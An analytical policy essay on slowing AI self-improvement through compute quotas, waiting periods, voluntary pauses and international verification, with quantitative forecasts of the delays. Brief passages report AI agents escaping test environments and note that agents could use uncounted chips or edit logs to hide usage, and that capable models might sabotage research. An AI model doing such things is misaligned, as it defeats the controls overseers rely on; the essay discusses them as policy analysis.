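Safety research is harder to separate from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can make a model follow its users' wishes more reliably, but it also made ChatGPT possible. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline.

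Lifland and colleagues try to avoid the question by requiring companies to publish what they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be doing all the work for results that every competitor could also use, so it would have little reason to try. But it might keep its best models and methods out of the published experiments, and safety research on outdated models is less useful. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a 5% minimum, allowing exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design, and raising the minimum to 25% if the arrangement works. Publication would also help Chinese developers, which is one reason the proposal limits it to safety research as long as the United States acts alone.

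A rule about which models may do research requires auditors to tell human work from AI work. The database would record which agent started each job and which jobs followed, so an auditor could trace a training run back to the model that launched it. But a researcher could ask a new model for an idea and type in the code by hand, and the log would show only a conversation and an ordinary experiment. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to classify such cases with practice. AI systems could read some of the logs, and they would be less likely than people to carry secrets to a competitor because an operator can erase their memories afterwards.

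Dean and Larsen do not think their basic system could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 5% for capability research could be using up to 11%. A looser cap would be easier to verify because the same error would matter much less. Their example of a slowdown leaves 20% for capability research.

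They also want false reports to carry legal consequences, for instance by including the reports in a company's financial disclosures. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes instead that developers file confidential quarterly reports on automated AI research with the federal government and report important changes within four business days. This would protect trade secrets, but it would not let companies see whether their competitors were slowing down too.

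### Quotas inside the company

An AI company could also limit research compute in real time by giving each team or agent a quota of chip-hours. The scheduler that assigns chips to its internal sandboxes could reject further jobs once the quota ran out, whereas a fortnightly report would reveal a breach only after the research was done.

The company could also use its own log to see all 800 trials of a search like the NanoGPT one together, along with the agent that started them, whereas a cloud provider might see only a few. But a quota on sandbox chips alone would leave out much of the loop, so the company would also have to count large training runs and inference by the models that propose ideas or rewrite their own scaffolds.

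Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI agents at more than one company left their test environments in 2026. A compute quota is effective only if agents stay contained. An agent that can reach other machines can use chips that the scheduler does not count, and an agent that can edit the log can hide what it used. The scheduler and the log therefore have to run on systems that the agents cannot change. Auditors could compare the log with measurements from outside those systems, such as those from network taps, which copy the traffic between machines.

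### Making new models wait

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, prefers to control when companies may use a new model for research. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out principles for a law on frontier AI companies. One of them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, is an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. He would also let regulators block the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute. He does not say where the thresholds should be.

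Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models.

If a company trains a better model every three months, a 14-day wait before its researchers can use each new model still gives them the newest one about 85% of the time. A 90-day wait keeps them one model behind, and a nine-month wait keeps them three behind. Research continues with older models in the meantime, so progress is delayed by less than the full wait.

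Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous abilities would arrive six model generations after full recursive self-improvement begins. A 14-day wait per generation would add up to 84 days, and a 90-day wait to about a year and a half. His criticism seems fair if the aim is to gain time for safety research. But a two-week trial could still show whether a company can keep a new model out of its research at all, which auditors would need to know before enforcing a longer wait.

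Waiting periods have some advantages over a fixed share of compute. The faster models improve, the further behind a fixed wait keeps research, so the rule has its largest effect when progress is most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly should expect the rule to be a small burden. A wait also delays the point at which a very capable model could sabotage research or shape the next model's aims. According to Lifland and colleagues, a fixed share of compute adds most of its extra time earlier, when models are weaker and the time is less valuable.

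A waiting period for new models would do little to slow compute-heavy research that people or older models can carry out, though. It would also require the hardest kind of audit, because auditors would have to determine whether the new model contributed to a piece of work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Both companies voluntarily paused some work in August and September, mainly over safety and security. None of these pauses was a general halt to research.

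In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended for deployment on its latest models. In this stage of training, a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for good attempts. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run resumed on 28 August, and the company began releasing Astra the following week. Rodriguez says outside testers had already told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe.

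In late September, OpenAI began a broader pause, stopping all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that the company said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic reported a narrower pause in a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

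Neither company appears to have published an estimate of how much these pauses slowed its progress. METR found that in October Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that does not show what would have happened without the pause. A company that stops one kind of training can also use the chips for other research. Without records of how the company used its compute, such a pause provides almost no evidence about compute limits.

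Anthropic's later delay shows how research can continue while a large training run is on hold. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 others were to follow. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wrote in his notes that smaller research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. If small experiments keep finding better methods, the delayed run could produce a stronger model than it would have in November.

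A hardwired pause could also cause unused improvements to build up. Lifland calls such a build-up a "software overhang" and warns that other developers could steal the improvements before training resumes. This is the main reason he wants limits on research as well as on training runs.

Competition also makes a voluntary pause hard to sustain. Rodriguez points out that today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a competitor had fully automated its research, the gap could be several months and could keep growing.

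### Verifying limits between states

An agreement between the United States and China would reduce this pressure, but each side would have to trust the checks on the other. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections, but inspectors might also spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

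The article considers a fairly modest agreement on AI, in which both countries would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and the countries could agree to provide logs. Special hardware could confirm how a chip had been used without revealing the training method. Even so, each additional check might expose valuable secrets, and protecting them would leave more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis would worsen this dilemma, because inspectors could learn more from the same data about legitimate secrets as well as cheating.

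A cap on research compute would be harder to verify than this agreement. Inspectors mainly need to know a run's size to check a declaration, but they would also need to know its purpose to check a cap. To learn the purpose, they would probably have to see code, data and conversations with models.

Lifland and colleagues think auditors inside American companies would be enough for a domestic rule, because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres. Because a state might do so, they want an international agreement to include network taps and other hardware checks, preferably with modifications that restrict chips to inference. Governments would also have to find any chips outside the agreement. If they had to act before this technology was ready, both countries might need to switch off most of their GPUs for a time.

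Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that rules can constrain both the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their claim is more plausible for companies under one government than for two rival states, because a government can punish a company that blocks an audit.

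*A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, published in The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to any such deal, argues that nobody could verify compliance in a country as large and authoritarian as China, so an agreement would slow only the United States. This underestimates how visible large data centres are. The argument is much more persuasive when applied to small experiments and to the work done inside large data centres.

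China would also need a reason to agree. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

The United States could still act first. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' compute or their use of AI researchers would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

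### Supporters and opponents

Amodei supported the July letter and went further in September. He argued for slowing down because AI was accelerating its own development and recent incidents had shown what badly aligned agents might do with greater abilities. He does not want to stop training or technical progress, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies use the time for safety research. His plan begins by placing outside evaluators in each company, a step Anthropic has accepted. Next come common limits for companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that he wants limited exemptions from competition law, which might otherwise stop companies from agreeing to slow down.

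In lectures in November, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, a number he presents as a subjective judgement. He thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

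OpenAI's Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. These limits would apply to the system's intelligence, and companies could still choose how much compute they use to develop it.

Others support preparing for a slowdown but are unsure about the slowdown itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would have the government act only if automated research passed a threshold of serious risk. The government would then encourage companies to move compute from the most dangerous research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues at IFP are not certain that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, especially if the government regulated badly. Slower progress could also delay medical treatments and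 economic growth.

President Trump opposes slowing frontier AI development and any binding regulation of AI. In September, the Associated Press reported that he had promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on controls and audits. He said the accord had "a tremendous self-policing aspect". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nothing in the accord legally compels the companies to change their behaviour. The companies state only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls.

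The public is closer to the letter's signatories. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The poll did not measure whether they would accept a particular limit or its drawbacks.

Congress could impose a cap over the president's veto, but only with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives after the November elections. Even if they all voted for a cap, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees better prospects for laws that protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents to Congress, and make companies secure their models against theft. The first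 two could help the government find out what companies are doing with their chips, but a company could comply with all three and still use 60% of its compute for capability research.

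## How much delay a restriction would buy

If factories stopped making accelerators, AI companies would be limited to the chips they already own. A cap on research compute would go further by taking most of those chips away from research. The two restrictions would delay self-improvement by very different amounts, and in both cases better algorithms would make up for some of the missing hardware.

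### Freezing the stock of chips

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A freeze would end that growth. Forecasters disagree about how much progress would continue without it.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates an AI company that has just automated all its research and gets no more compute. Thirty AI systems replace each researcher. Each system is as capable as the researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. They measure progress in years at the recent pace, when compute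 was growing too. They assume that software accounted for half of that pace, so three years of AI progress takes six years' worth of software improvements.

In the simulation, automation speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times software doubles when total research labour to date doubles. If the returns are above 1, progress accelerates until software approaches its limits, which are estimated to be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. The median estimate of the returns is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

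By their reasoning, a freeze more than halves the returns in this model but leaves the central estimate above 1. They start from 1.4, a figure for image recognition, and raise it to about 4 to include gains in capability and improvements after pretraining. To account for the freeze, they lower it to 3 because the company cannot keep adding experiment compute, then to 1.7 because larger hardware no longer opens up new easy improvements. They finally lower it to 1.2 to allow for ideas becoming harder to find by 2030. The step from 3 to 1.7 is based on comparing just two estimates for image recognition, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of ability and every nine months on another measure.

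The simulation also sets σ, the ease of replacing compute with labour, at 1. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, the ceiling on research effort would rule out even the smallest speed-up in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden say readers should not trust the exact numbers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is within the 10 to 40% that Davidson gave for a gain of this size.

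If the simulation is roughly right, a government that waited for full automation before freezing compute would get much less from the freeze. Before the speed-up, a freeze would directly remove half of progress. Once software progress reached eight times its old speed, overall progress would run at 4.5 times its old pace with compute still growing and four times with compute frozen, so a freeze would directly remove only a ninth. It would still lower the returns to research.

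Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which compute matters far more. They assume that experiment compute is the only input that drives algorithmic progress. With A for algorithmic efficiency, T for training compute and E for experiment compute, the model is:

time horizon = F(A × T)

pace of improvement ∝ E^λ × A^(1−β)

F is an unknown function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which can happen in this model only if F is a power law. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve that of the horizon, and if compute stopped growing, exponential growth in the horizon would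 eventually stop too.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons. They call the result consistent with the theory but not decisive, because the data cover only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

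OpenAI's own spending projections have compute growing at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, under those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, month-long tasks come seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer still, with the one for week-long tasks at 50% reliability growing from two years to seven.

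These dates are probably too late. They assume that time horizons double every seven months, but METR's figures since 2023 imply a doubling time of about 131 days. The model also assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, and halving the growth of compute then slows horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes staff grow only 1.6-fold a year, and automated researchers could multiply much faster. The two forecasts differ mainly because Davidson and Houlden include AI labour, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out. So the optimistic view of a freeze applies best to the period before AI does most of the research.

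### Cutting the stock to a tenth

A cut is easier to analyse because it reduces research effort immediately. Suppose AI has already raised research labour to ten times its starting level, experiment compute is still at its starting level, and the two have equal weight in the production function (α = 0.5). A government then removes nine-tenths of the experiment compute.

| σ | Effort before | Effort after | Effort falls by a factor of | Pace falls by a factor of |
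|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

At σ = 0.5, effort after the cut is 1/(0.5/0.1 + 0.5/10), or about 0.2. Compute was already the scarce input, so losing most of it reduces effort almost as much as losing most of both inputs would. At σ = 2, the abundant labour makes up for most of the loss.

That labour may also depend on chips. If AI systems do all the research and their inference compute also falls tenfold, research effort falls tenfold whatever σ is, because both inputs shrink by the same factor. If people supply one of the original ten units of labour, that unit remains, and effort falls by a factor of 6 to 9.6 across the three values of σ.

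Cutting research effort slows progress less than proportionally, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden set λ, the exponent that accounts for this duplication, to 0.6, so a tenfold cut in effort slows progress about fourfold (10^0.6). The last column of the table uses the same exponent. In another calculation, they assume that only labour is duplicated, so a tenfold cut in both inputs would slow progress about 6.3-fold. Experiments can duplicate each other too, so the true figure may be between fourfold and 6.3-fold.

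A survey for *AI 2027* suggests a smaller effect. AI researchers estimated that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. With research labour at its starting level, the formula gives a slowdown of 64% at σ = 0.5, 50% at σ = 1 and 39% at σ = 2, so the survey result fits easy substitution best. But the respondents were guessing about the effect of losing experiments, without also losing AI systems that do research.

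### How soon better algorithms make up the loss

A cut in compute also shrinks the training run for the next model. Better algorithms can offset this, but nobody knows how fast they improve. Epoch AI's article collects estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, which includes improvements after pretraining, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

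Many central estimates fall between threefold and tenfold. Ho and other researchers put the gain in pretraining at threefold in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold from time horizons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, or ninefold for only the models with the best algorithms of their time.

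Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end of estimates of algorithmic progress, finding about 1.6-fold a year in the NanoGPT speedrun with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This method measures how fast later developers can match a known level, which may be much easier than reaching it for the first time.

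The table shows how long a company would need to offset a tenfold cut in training compute. The last column assumes the cut also slows efficiency growth fourfold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Estimate | Years at the old pace | Years if gains slow fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 4.9 | 20 |
| 3 times | Ho and others, 2024 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 | 5.1 |
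| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 0.6 | 2.2 |

A cut in compute would still hold the company back after two years. With efficiency growing threefold a year, the company needs 2.1 years to train a model as good as the one it could have trained on the day of the cut. On the industry's old trend, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would have grown more than 200-fold in that time.

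The delay also depends on whether the company may start adding chips again. If its stock of chips is cut once to a tenth and then grows at its old rate, its training runs stay ten times smaller than they would have been, which sets it back about 11 months on the industry trend. The slope that Whitfill and colleagues estimate gives a similar delay. It implies that a tenfold cut shortens a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.8, or about 11 months of growth if the horizon doubles every seven months.

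Research effort also stays ten times smaller, so efficiency gradually falls behind what it would have been without the restriction. If the return to research is 1, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency ends up at a tenth of that level, and the total delay grows from 11 months to about 21. The delay would be longer if slower progress also left the company with less capable AI researchers, an effect the calculation leaves out.

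The fourfold slowdown may be an overestimate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) analyzes compute caps and concludes that only very tight ones would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. A leading company with a tenth of its chips could still run millions of small trials. It could also improve its models with better data, which Ho thinks explain much of the measured gain in efficiency. He notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. A company under a cap could keep buying training data from people, although it would have fewer chips for producing synthetic data.

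A long shortage might also turn researchers towards methods that save compute, as Cunningham and colleagues expect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether blocking access to compute would speed up algorithmic progress. The evidence so far suggests these savings are real but limited. In experiments with small nanoGPT models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the improvements which help at every scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. On a logarithmic scale, adopting them would offset a little over half of a tenfold cut in compute, and only for a developer not already using them. The study concludes that hardware limits could slow progress but would not stop it.

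Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for very small training runs, of about 10^16 operations, may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold for hardware that doubled in performance every two years. At that rate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold saving in compute takes almost eight years. Researchers might progress faster under a long restriction, but this estimate gives little reason to expect them to make up for a large cut in compute within a year or two.

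### When the limits end

The delay from a restriction can also shrink over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses at one level of capability while its stock of compute keeps growing. The pause delays the next milestone by its full length but delays later ones by less, because the laboratory restarts with more compute than it had when it stopped. If its stock triples every year, a six-month pause leaves it with 1.7 times as much compute.

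Faster catch-up after a pause can reduce total risk. In the model, each month at a dangerous level of capability adds risk, so a pause that teaches nothing about safety increases the total if compute does not grow. If compute grows during the pause, the laboratory spends less time at the later dangerous levels, which can more than make up for the wait. But if risk rises more than proportionally with speed, the rush after a pause could add danger. The paper notes that the AI Futures Project has warned of a very fast takeoff (a jump from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems) if an international agreement ends while a large amount of compute sits unused.

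This objection is strongest against limits on use. It is weaker when factories never make the chips or governments retire them, because there is no idle hardware to switch back on. Under the minimum shares that Lifland and colleagues suggest, a company's research allowance might rise from 5% back to 60% overnight. That twelvefold increase equals nearly a year of growth in effective compute on the industry trend. A government could spread it over about 11 months by doubling the allowance every three months, but only if it is still in control when the limit ends, because companies will probably not wait for a timetable if an agreement collapses.

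The "software overhang" that worries Lifland, a stockpile of ideas not yet tried at large scale, is harder to deal with. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A stockpile built from small trials would therefore contain many failures, and developers would need large runs to find out which ideas work. This would slow progress from the stockpile but not prevent it, since a few successes like the Transformer could be worth more than all the rest.

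### Training beyond the reach of the limits

Better algorithms also help people outside the rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that algorithms improve threefold to 60-fold a year, and warns that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds. Eventually a developer might train a dangerous model on a small cluster that nobody monitors. If a single consumer GPU were enough to train one, controls on compute would probably become infeasible, according to the paper.

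Training a model that needs 10^26 operations today would take 3,200 H100s running at full speed for a year. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a single H100 could do the same job in a year after about 7.3 years. At tenfold, this would take 3.5 years, and at 60-fold only two. The longer estimates are more believable if governments also restrict research. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that gains measured on large runs may not carry over to small ones. But even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed threshold would remain useful for years rather than decades.

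Developers could also split a large run across many sites, using methods that let the sites exchange results less often. Under Epoch AI's lower assumption, training GPT-4.5 took 86 million chip-hours. In principle, about 610 sites could supply that in a year with 16 chips each, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows in an unmonitored cluster. Linking the sites would break the treaty's rule on networked chips, but inspectors would have to discover the link. If efficiency tripled each year, training the same model two years later would take only about 70 sites.

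A company can hide chips by spreading training across more sites, but this would not make up for a cut in its total stock to a tenth. Distributed training is therefore a problem mainly for thresholds on cluster size, and much less for a limit on chip production or a count of every chip. It also matters more for final training runs than for the search for ideas, which already consists largely of separate small trials.

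Companies and countries that never accepted the limits could also shorten the delay. If only the United States restricted its companies, other developers could keep going and perhaps buy the chips that American companies no longer wanted. ChinaTalk's estimates put the American lead over Chinese developers at roughly six to 14 months. If American models stopped improving and Chinese developers kept their pace, the world's frontier would start moving again after about that long, even if the restriction held American companies back for years.

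Followers can copy leaders through distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. But as Ho points out, distillation alone does not let a developer exceed the best model anyone has trained. If a restriction stopped the leaders from advancing, followers could quickly catch up, but they would then need their own experiments and large training runs to go further. A restriction on all the leading developers could therefore last considerably longer than one on a single country.

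### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who has written about automating software engineering for the company Mechanize, argues that a deliberate slowdown would be costly and achieve little because existing bottlenecks already hold AI progress back. Davidson and Houlden say that he and Ege Erdil doubt a software explosion could continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Effective compute has recently grown by more than that each year.

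Data may be one of these bottlenecks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that much of what an AI would need to learn either exists only in people's heads or would have to come from studies nobody has done. If every employee of TSMC, the chipmaker, wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings before they could begin. Their first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could stretch a takeoff over several years.

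Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that missing data would slow the early stages but argues that it would not stop the acceleration. An AI that invents a replacement for the Transformer would have few examples from which to learn the new method. It could generate millions for itself, but that would take time. The next replacement would cause a similar delay, so each step would take longer than it otherwise would, but later steps could still be faster than earlier ones. This argument is reasonable for AI research, where a program can often produce and check its own examples. It is less convincing for skills like running a company, because the results take years to arrive.

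Barnett's two complaints also partly conflict. If compute is the bottleneck, withholding chips would delay the benefits of better AI but also slow self-improvement. If data or human judgement is the bottleneck, withholding research chips would buy little time but also delay few of those benefits. The company would then mostly lose money, some of which it could recover by selling the spare capacity to customers. His objection is strongest if progress is already slow enough for safety research and institutions to keep up, since extra time would then be worth little. METR's finding that the pace doubled at Anthropic makes such slow progress harder to assume, though the finding covers only well-specified tasks.

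A government unsure whether Barnett is right could wait, as IFP suggests, until automated research passes a threshold of serious risk. Waiting would do little harm if bottlenecks hold. But a freeze on chips directly removes a much smaller share of progress after automation than before it, so a government that waited would probably need to cut research compute, including the chips that run automated researchers, to get the same delay.
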